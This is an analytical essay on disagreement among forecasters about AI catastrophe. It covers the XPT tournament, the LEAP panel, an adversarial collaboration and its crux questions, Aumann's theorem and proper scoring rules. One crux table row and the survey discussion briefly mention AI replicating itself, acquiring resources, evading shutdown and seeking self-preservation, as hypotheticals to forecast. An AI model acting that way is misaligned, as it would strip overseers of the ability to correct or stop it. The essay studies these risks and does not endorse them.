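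Suppose Anna thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2040, and Ben thinks it is equally likely to arrive in 2040 or 2050. Between 2030 and 2040, Anna's curve is at 50% and Ben's is at zero. Between 2040 and 2050, Anna's is at 100% and Ben's is at 50%. The curves are 50 percentage points apart for 20 years, so the area between them is 0.5 × 20 = 10 years. This is also the difference between Anna's average date, 2035, and Ben's, 2045. The area always equals the difference in average dates when one curve never drops below the other.

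Suppose Clara is split evenly between 2030 and 2050, and Dan is sure of 2040. Their average dates are the same, but their curves are 50 points apart from 2030 to 2050, so the area between them is again 10 years. Someone who compared only the averages would think they agreed, even though Clara would want safeguards ready by 2030 and Dan would see no hurry.

If the event may never happen, an analyst has to stop measuring at a fixed date, such as 2100, and report that date with the result. For example, if one forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and a sceptic gives it 40%, their curves level off at those heights, and every extra century then adds 40 years to the area between them. For quantities that could vary by orders of magnitude, such as spending on AI, it makes sense to measure the area on a logarithmic scale.

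### Uncertainty within forecasters and disagreement between them

A panel's forecasts of a quantity can be spread out because each member is unsure, because the members disagree, or both. If every member has equal weight, the variance of the combined forecast splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average of the members' own variances + variance of the members' means.

For example, two forecasters predict what share of work AI will assist. Their means are 10% and 16%, and each has a standard deviation of 4 points. The average variance within forecasters is 4² = 16. The means are each 3 points from their average of 13%, so the variance between forecasters is 3² = 9. The total is 25, of which 64% is uncertainty and 36% is disagreement.

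In LEAP, forecasters' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each make up about half of the total variance, but the split varies by question. Murphy and colleagues attribute 53% of the variance to forecasters' own uncertainty for the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2030. For the share of new-drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, the figure is 41% in 2030 and 48% in 2040. Experts disagree more about the drug share in 2040 than in 2030, but their own uncertainty grows even faster.

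The 2040 drug forecasts show both the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another. The typical expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 10% and 43%, and the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 10% to 50%. The pooled distribution, which includes both kinds of spread, has quartiles of 8.4% and 53.8%. Someone who saw only the medians would miss the experts' own uncertainty, which accounts for 48% of the pooled variance. Removing all disagreement would therefore reduce the standard deviation by only about 30%, because it is the square root of the variance.

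This method works poorly for a rare yes-or-no event. If one forecaster gives 0.38% and another gives 3%, disagreement accounts for only 1% of the total variance. For 50% and 90% it accounts for 19%, though the two pairs are about equally far apart in log-odds. Almost all the variance of a rare event comes from not knowing whether it will happen, so disagreement can account for very little of it. LEAP's near-even split covers forecasts in which experts could express their own uncertainty about a quantity, and it should not be assumed to hold for extinction.

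Murphy and colleagues compare groups with another measure, Cliff's δ. It is the chance that a randomly chosen expert gives a higher figure than a randomly chosen member of the public, minus the chance of the reverse. For self-driving trips in 2030, δ is 0.26 for the median forecasts. If ties are rare, the expert gives the higher figure about 63% of the time, so the groups differ reliably but overlap a good deal. Cliff's δ depends only on the order of the answers, so it is the same in percentages and in log-odds.

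### The main dataset

The XPT is still the main source on long-run disagreement about AI. It ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Hadshar's overview, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reverses the numbers of superforecasters and experts, which cannot be right because its own table counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.

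Participants went through four stages.

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together, and asked for another revision.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and could revise once more.

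All participants had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and wrote more than five million words. In the episode that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that the organisers spent about six months on the definitions, because earlier estimates of AI "risk" covered anything from annoyance to extinction.

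The table gives the medians for AI, in Hadshar's figures, with two measures of the gap.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in points | Distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 1.57 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 0.91 |
| Over 10% of people die, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 1.55 |
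| Over 10% of people die, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.3 | 0.85 |
| Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 0.80 |

The gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' median forecasts of extinction is more than a hundred times larger for 2100 than for 2030 in percentage points, but less than half as large in log-odds. The groups disagree partly about timing. The superforecasters put over nine-tenths of the century's extinction risk after 2050, judging by their medians, while the AI experts put less than two-thirds of it there. A reader who looked only at 2100, the date most summaries quote, would miss the question on which the two groups' odds are furthest apart.

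The choice of measure also affects comparisons between topics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, in percentage points. For extinction caused by nuclear weapons by 2100, the medians were 0.55% among nuclear experts and 0.074% among superforecasters. That gap is only about half a percentage point, but in log-odds it is 0.87, almost the same as for AI. The ratio between expert and superforecaster forecasts of extinction is therefore not evidence that AI is a special case.

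After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who responded raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The gap between the two medians nearly tripled in percentage points but shrank by about a sixth in log-odds. Different expectations about AGI by 2070 therefore seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement about the odds of extinction. The comparison is rough because fewer than 25 AI experts answered and the follow-up survey did not define extinction in detail.

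The medians also describe only the people who chose to take part and stayed, and another sample of AI specialists could easily have given a different figure. Half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion did not change either group's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds no correlation between accuracy on the questions resolved so far and beliefs about existential risk.

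### The spread inside each group

The institute published the individual answers, which differ far more than the medians do. For the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. This range is hard to see on a chart with an ordinary linear scale. Half of the superforecasters gave 0.38% or less, so their answers clump together at the bottom even though some are many orders of magnitude apart.

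The AI experts' estimates for 2100 were more concentrated. Two of the 29 gave far lower estimates than the others, and the rest were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. For 2030, the AI experts' estimates covered about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 general existential risk specialists agreed more closely than any other group on the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, with estimates that varied by one or two orders of magnitude.

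A range depends only on the two most extreme answers, so percentiles describe a group better than the factor of 100 billion does. Across all XPT participants who gave an answer above zero, the 5th percentile for AI extinction by 2100 was just under 1 in a million and the 95th was about 37%. These differ by a factor of roughly 400,000. In log-odds the gap is 5.8 units, more than six times the gap between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts' median. Knowing whether someone is a superforecaster or an AI expert therefore does little to predict their answer.

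The standard deviation can give the wrong impression of how far apart forecasters are. For AI extinction by 2030, the tournament's report lists a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points among superforecasters, whose median was 0.0001%. One superforecaster gave 21.9% in the first stage. A single answer that high among 88, with the rest near zero, is enough to produce a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the reported figure reflects that person's answer more than the other 87.

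A confidence interval around a group's median makes forecasters look closer together than they are, because it measures how precisely the median was estimated. It narrows as more people take part, even if they disagree as much as ever, and it can be especially narrow when many of them pick the same round number. In the tournament, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval for total extinction risk by 2100 is only twice the lower end, but this doesn't show that they nearly agreed.

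### Zeros and tiny numbers

Seven of the 163 participants who answered the question put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and six of the seven were superforecasters. Zero has no finite log-odds, so on that scale these seven are infinitely far from everyone else. Taken literally, their answer also means that no evidence could change their minds, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. Some may have thought extinction from AI was impossible, while others probably had a small number in mind and rounded it down.

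Medians and quartiles can include the zeros because they depend only on the order of the answers. A standard deviation on a logarithmic scale has to leave the zeros out, which understates the spread. A logarithmic chart needs an arbitrary stand-in value for them, such as 1 in a quadrillion.

An answer such as 1 in 100 billion is harder to interpret. Nobody can directly check the calibration of a forecaster who gives such answers, since checking even forecasts of 1 in a million would require about a million comparable cases. The public survey showed that such small numbers can depend heavily on the answer format and the examples. Some tournament participants also complained of careless work, including cases of the same person giving a higher probability for 2030 than for 2050, which is incoherent.

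The superforecasters' medians suggest that small probabilities carried some meaning. For extinction by 2030, they gave 0.0001% for AI, 0.0004% for natural causes other than pandemics, and 0.001% for nuclear weapons. For extinction by 2100, they ranked AI first, at 0.38%, well above nuclear weapons at 0.074%. This makes sense for people who doubted in 2022 that AI would become very powerful within eight years but thought it might within eighty. A group's ranking of the risks deserves more trust than the order of magnitude of an individual answer.

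The very lowest numbers also seem hard to justify, even if people sincerely believe them. Suppose a forecaster's reasoning leads to 1 in 100 billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake and that the risk is really 1%. The overall probability is then about 1 in 100,000, a million times higher than the original answer. To stay at 1 in 100 billion, the forecaster would need almost perfect confidence in an argument about a technology that did not yet exist.

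One check is to raise every answer below 1 in a million to that level and see what changes. The XPT medians stay the same, the zeros become usable, and the superforecasters' range for 2100 falls from 11 orders of magnitude to about 6. Some averages change a great deal because a few extreme answers can dominate them.

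## Why informed forecasters stay apart, and whether they should

The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration finished eight weeks of discussion at 0.12% and 20%. Both figures are coherent, but everyone involved could read the same material, so it is natural to think somebody made a mistake. The argument that informed people should agree has four premises.

1. They are answering the same question.
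2. They have shared their evidence.
3. They are about equally good at judging it.
4. A body of evidence supports only one credence, or else everyone started from the same prior, the probability they held before seeing any of the evidence.

If all four premises are true and two forecasters give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, and neither has any special reason to think it is the other. Both should therefore revise their probabilities until they agree. Anyone who thinks informed forecasters can reasonably keep disagreeing has to reject one of the premises or this last step.

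### Aumann's theorem

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior and update by Bayes' rule must give an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge, even if they never show each other their evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

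The proof starts with the set of all situations that the pair's common knowledge leaves open. The first person's possible observations divide this set into parts. Because that person's probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same number, *p*, in every part. An event that has probability *p* in every part also has probability *p* in the whole set. The same reasoning shows that the second person's probability, *q*, is the event's probability in the whole set. Both calculations use the same prior, so *p* = *q*.

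Suppose two forecasters both start by giving a catastrophe a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. One privately learns of evidence that is six times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and moves to 40%. The other learns of evidence that is only a third as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and moves to 3.6%. When they exchange these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, both forecasters should multiply their original odds by 6 and by 1/3. They end at odds of 2 to 9, or 18%, whereas averaging their two figures would give about 22%.

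Real forecasters rarely meet these conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and adds that making everyone's honest probabilities common knowledge can be difficult. Different priors can keep forecasters in disagreement indefinitely. If one starts at 10% and another at 0.1%, and they agree on the strength of every later piece of evidence, their odds will always differ by a factor of 111. On de Finetti's view of probability, no rule determines which starting probability was right.

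### When an equal disagrees

Philosophers have asked what a person should do on learning that an "epistemic peer", someone equally capable with the same evidence, has reached a different answer. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each friend should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely to be right.

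Adam Elga defended a similar position in the same year, arguing that a peer's view deserves as much weight as one's own. He pointed out that people who favoured their own view could judge themselves probably right in each of a long series of disagreements, then conclude that they were the better judge without ever checking an answer.

Thomas Kelly objects that such "conciliatory" views neglect the original evidence. In 2005, Kelly argued that people who have weighed the evidence correctly need not change their view just because a peer has weighed it badly. In a 2010 paper, Kelly gave the disagreement some weight but still counted the original evidence. If only the disagreement counted, two people who had both misread the evidence could become reasonable just by averaging their views. This "steadfast" position is hard to apply, because people who have misread the evidence usually feel as sure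 as those who haven't.

The conciliatory philosophers also limit their advice in ways that matter for AI forecasts. Elga pointed out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither side has grounds to regard the other as a peer on it. Christensen allows a diner to dismiss a friend's answer if the friend calculates each person's share as more than the whole bill. A superforecaster may find a 20% chance of extinction similarly absurd, and a safety researcher may think the same of one in a million.

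### Months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the XPT's organisers gave participants incentives to share persuasive arguments, yet four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Critics suspected the debate had been too shallow. One blogger thought many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction before, and a participant had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

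The adversarial collaboration, which ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, partly tested these explanations. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and given good reasons. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the concerned participants.

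The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The medians that some accounts quote, 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned participants, are the starting figures. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited new government and public attention to AI after GPT-4's release, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate only to correct a typing error. At the end, the highest sceptic was at 2% and the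 lowest concerned participant at 2.4%, so the groups still did not overlap.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. That is mostly right, but the summaries had at least one important gap. The concerned group's own list of arguments began with the claim that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out this claim.

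The study also selected people who were unlikely to agree. All the sceptics had kept their forecasts below 1% throughout the XPT's long debate, so their persistence doesn't show how a typical newcomer would respond to the same arguments. Scientists in other fields don't always change their minds in adversarial collaborations either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

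### A broader question narrows the gap

The two groups in the collaboration used the same definition of existential catastrophe, so they were answering the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about less extreme outcomes and longer periods. The groups disagreed much more about existential catastrophe than about how badly AI might turn out. The six bad outcomes in the table are three routes to extinction, the loss of half the population, and two ways average well-being could fall below 4 out of 10.

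| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 2.32 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 1.67 |
| Any of six bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.82 |
| Any of six bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 0.19 |

Broadening the outcome while keeping the deadline at 2100 removes almost two-thirds of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. Part of this agreement is superficial. The groups were worried about different things, and their totals became similar partly because the broader outcome added risks that the sceptics considered more likely than the concerned group did. The sceptics' median for a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI was 4%, twice the concerned group's. For AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100,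 the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. The concerned group put nearly all of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics put more of it in later centuries. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics expected a long delay because they thought some important tasks would still need humans, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to deploy powerful systems.

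Forecasts about the next thousand years are weak evidence of agreement because nobody has shown they can make them well. Still, several sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one called a 1% risk "a high risk". A reader who saw only the 0.12% figure could easily mistake them for optimists.

### The search for a crux

People who share all the evidence available now may still agree about which future evidence would change their minds. A crux is a question whose answer would provide such evidence, and finding good cruxes was the collaboration's main task. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. This produced 33 quick questions, all with answers due by 2030. Four questions then received about an hour of each person's time.

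For each crux, a participant gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers calculated the probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen, because the two possibilities have to average out to the person's current estimate. They then scored the crux by its value of information, the amount that a person expects to learn from the answer:

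*c* × *D*(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*u*₀, *u*).

Here *c* is the probability that the event happens, *u* is the current probability of catastrophe, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the probabilities of catastrophe if the event does and does not happen. The function *D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log₁₀(*a* / *b*) + (1 − *a*) log₁₀[(1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)] measures how much a change from *b* to *a* matters.

For example, suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. They give a crux event a 35% chance, and would move from 20% to 28% if it happened and to 15.7% if it did not. This crux scores 0.0045. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would score 0.217, so the crux provides about 2% of the information the person could gain. That share was typical of the concerned group's best questions.

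The table gives the groups' median answers for five cruxes. Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned, sceptical) | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 22.8%, 0.1% |
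| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their odds of catastrophe | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.1% | 32.4%, 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% | 16.7%, 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 0.2% | 18.9%, 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25%, 10% | 25%, 0.1% | 25%, 0.1% |

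Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. In both groups, the median person would not change their probability of catastrophe if US growth sped up, testing of AI systems became compulsory, or AI became a partisan issue.

To find the cruxes that would bring people together, the researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant, making 121 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much each person would gain, on a logarithmic score for accuracy, by adopting the other's probability if the other were right. The two gains add up to the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. A crux is "convergent" if the pair should expect its answer to reduce this total.

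The best crux was the question in the table's first row, about whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find these abilities by the end of 2030. In its quick or its longer version, it was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. In the pair with the median score, "Blake" was at 0.2% and "Yael" at 22.9%. The two forecasters would move to 0.22% and 30.5% if testers found the abilities, and to 0.196% and 19.4% if they did not. Weighting these two results by the pair's combined 22% chance of a positive finding, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement. The same figures give a reduction of about 4.6% when the gap is measured in percentage points and less than 2% when it is measured in log-odds.

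Most of this small improvement would come from a negative answer, which would lower Yael's estimate and leave Blake's almost unchanged. A positive answer would widen the gap between them to about 30 points. The best near-term crux could therefore bring the two sides closer mainly by making the concerned side less concerned if several years pass without bad news, rather than by moving both sides to a figure in the middle.

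In principle, a crux could close much more of the gap. The researchers describe an imaginary pair at 1% and 40% who agree that extinction is very likely if there is explosive economic growth and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so learning the answer would bring their forecasts almost completely together. Among the real participants, the concerned group gave a 43% chance, and the sceptics 2%, that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. But participants also disagreed about the effect of such growth. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI. Learning the answer would therefore widen the gap for the typical pair.

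The scores are low partly for a mathematical reason. A person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so someone who now gives 0.1% cannot coherently see more than a 10% chance of later giving 1% or more. Also, no question answered by 2030 could settle what will happen over the following 70 years.

The answers were also unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put a catastrophe at 37% if AI had killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. In the hour-long version of the question, the figure was 17%, which is below their estimate without any incidents. Although the concerned participants had mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, several lowered theirs during the project because of governments' response to AI. The 5% is therefore a rough estimate of how much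 these 22 people expected to converge, and they could behave quite differently in 2030.

### How much evidence agreement would take

A sceptic would need evidence that multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 208 to move from 0.12% to 20%. The median sceptic thought that a positive finding by METR would raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, about a tenfold increase in the odds. Two independent findings of that strength, plus a third piece of evidence that doubled the odds, would be roughly enough.

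But if the concerned group gave the same evidence the same weight, it would move from 20% to 98%, and the two groups would be as far apart in log-odds as before. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would take the concerned group down to 0.12% and the sceptics to 0.0006%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of 208, but the gap in probability would be only about a tenth of a percentage point, and few decisions would depend on it.

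New data that both groups interpret in the same way would not bring their log-odds together; they would have to respond differently to what they learn. They could meet at 1.7% if each found reasons to change its odds by a factor of about 14 in the other's direction. This could happen if each group discovered a mistake in its own reasoning, or if the sceptics had underrated evidence that the concerned group had already taken into account.

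### Knowledge and competence

One possible reason for the disagreement is that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with eight technical concepts.

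The answers formed two clusters. One combined the views that AI is a controllable tool, that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other combined the views that AI is an uncontrollable agent and that it will develop a drive to preserve itself. Field found the clusters by looking at which answers tended to go together, so they don't show that every expert belongs to one camp or the other. On several statements, the academics' average was close to neutral.

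Familiarity with safety research was low. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. According to the results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, though the survey's abstract gives that figure as the share who had heard of it. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

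Even this weak link doesn't show that ignorance causes scepticism, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and these few respondents may account for some of the correlation. The survey's one experiment does little to support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages, three warning about technology and one from an ordinary news article. Opinions changed only slightly, and Field could not establish that the passages had any effect.

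The safety researchers, in turn, were somewhat less familiar than other respondents with standard machine learning concepts, so each camp could say that the other lacked relevant expertise. Field measured respondents' agreement with statements, not their probabilities, so the results can't show how much of a gap such as 0.12% to 20% comes from differences in knowledge. Most of that gap remained after many hours of reading and discussion in the adversarial collaboration.

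### The same facts, read differently

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) looked for the exact points at which arguments about AI diverge. The study used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast up to March 2026, and to sort each premise into one of five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. It then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments and identified "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the others were settled.

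Across 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. Current facts made up nearly 39% of the premises, about twice their share of the root disagreements. According to the study, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a failure before it became irreversible.

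Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. But they worked from summaries written by the models, so they could not catch anything the summaries left out, and they did not check how the disagreements were classified. Podcast guests also choose what to say in public, and most of the pairs never debated each other. The percentages are therefore approximate, though the finding that values play a minor part fits with the adversarial collaboration.

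In the collaboration, the two groups started from different assumptions about what normally happens. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, and thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

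These starting points can lead to very different probabilities even when every step sounds reasonable. If extinction requires five failures, each with a 25% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.25⁵, or 0.1%. If survival requires five safeguards to hold, each with a 95% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. These results are close to the two groups' original medians. Both calculations are coherent, and the evidence available in 2023 did not show which described the problem better.

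Rosenberg and colleagues call this a difference in worldview, and say the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed. One replied that this trust would count as a worldview only if the concerned group extended it to such arguments on other topics, and could otherwise be special pleading. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever their usual habits. A third answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. The third reader's point about forecasting records has some force, but those records come mostly from short-run questions, where slow change is usually a safe assumption.

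### Whether they should move

The disagreement seems to differ most from the restaurant bill case in how each side judges the other's competence. The median sceptic would not change their forecast at all if three of the five alignment researchers halved their odds, and one sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group would change their forecasts if superforecasters changed their minds, but much less than if alignment researchers did. As in Elga's abortion example, neither side fully accepts the other as a peer.

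Both sides can give reasons for distrusting the other's judgment, but the reasons are partly circular. If a sceptic distrusts alignment researchers only because their odds seem too high, the distrust gives the sceptic no new reason to reject those odds. A fair judgment of the other side's competence needs evidence from outside the dispute, such as its forecasts on other questions or its technical knowledge. Superforecasters have the better record in general forecasting and safety researchers know more about the subject, but neither advantage clearly outweighs the other.

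So the premises about competence and a common starting point are both doubtful, and people can stay apart without being irrational. But that doesn't justify a 208-fold gap. A forecaster who sees even a 10% chance that the other group's reasoning is right should give that group's estimate a 10% weight. A sceptic at 0.12% would then move to about 2.1%, and a concerned participant at 20% to about 18%. The sceptic would move much further in log-odds, because the 10% weight multiplies the low estimate many times over but reduces the high one by only about a tenth. To avoid moving, the sceptic would have to be much more than 90% sure that the concerned group is wrong, which is a strong claim about a question on which nobody has a track record.

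### What new evidence did

Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on at least one broad question since LEAP began. In the panel's first wave, in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, and it repeated the question in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The question used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is an impact comparable to that of agriculture, and Level 10 is one comparable to the rise of humans.

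| Group | Mean level, Wave 1 | Mean level, Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17. By Wave 8, their distributions were nearly identical. Experts gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, while superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The superforecasters even expected some milestones sooner than the experts. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

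These means cover the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both waves, so the change does not come from new people joining the panel. The obvious explanation is nine months of AI progress, which seems to have done more to bring the groups together than months of debate did in the XPT. But the survey can't separate the effect of that progress from that of seeing the experts' published forecasts. Individual forecasts also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Of the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by as much.

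The scale measures how large AI's impact is, not whether it is good or bad. Either a cure for most diseases or a war that killed a billion people could put AI at Level 9. In the same wave, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, so a larger expected impact does not imply a gloomier forecast.

The change weakens one explanation for the disagreement about catastrophe, that superforecasters expect little from AI. It doesn't show that the two groups' catastrophe odds have converged. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides were already about 90% sure that powerful AI would arrive this century, but their odds of an existential catastrophe still differed 208-fold.

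## How probabilities are scored, and what scores cannot detect

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a 99.88% chance of reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe, and the concerned group gave 80%. That outcome would refute neither forecast, because a single outcome can contradict only a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1. It would be weak evidence in favour of the sceptics, who gave it a probability only 1.25 times as high as the concerned group did.

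A set of forecasts is easier to test than a single one. If a forecaster is right to give 10% to each of 100 independent events, about 10 should happen, and there is only about a 1 in 500 chance that 20 or more will. If 20 do happen, there is good reason to distrust the forecaster, even though no single forecast has been refuted. But if all 100 events depend on whether AI progress continues, most of them may happen or fail together, and the 100 forecasts may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

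### Two scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, so forecasts with different probabilities can be tested together. The best-known rule comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which proposed it for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The original version also adds the same amount for the "no" side, which doubles every score. The log score is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Lower is better for both scores. A forecast of 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of 0.22 if the event happens, or 0.64 and 1.61 respectively if it does not.

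Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they hold. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus gives an example of a reasonable-looking rule that is not proper, a reward equal to the probability a person gave to the correct outcome. Under this rule, someone who knows that a die is fair expects a reward of 0.72 for giving a six its true chance of 17%, but 0.80 for saying 5%. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, proved that a gambling-style score seismologists have used to rank earthquake models is improper with three or more competitors, because it favours models that depart from the average of the others.

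The proofs for the Brier and log scores take one line each. Let *q* be the probability a person holds and *p* the one they report.

- Brier: the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*.
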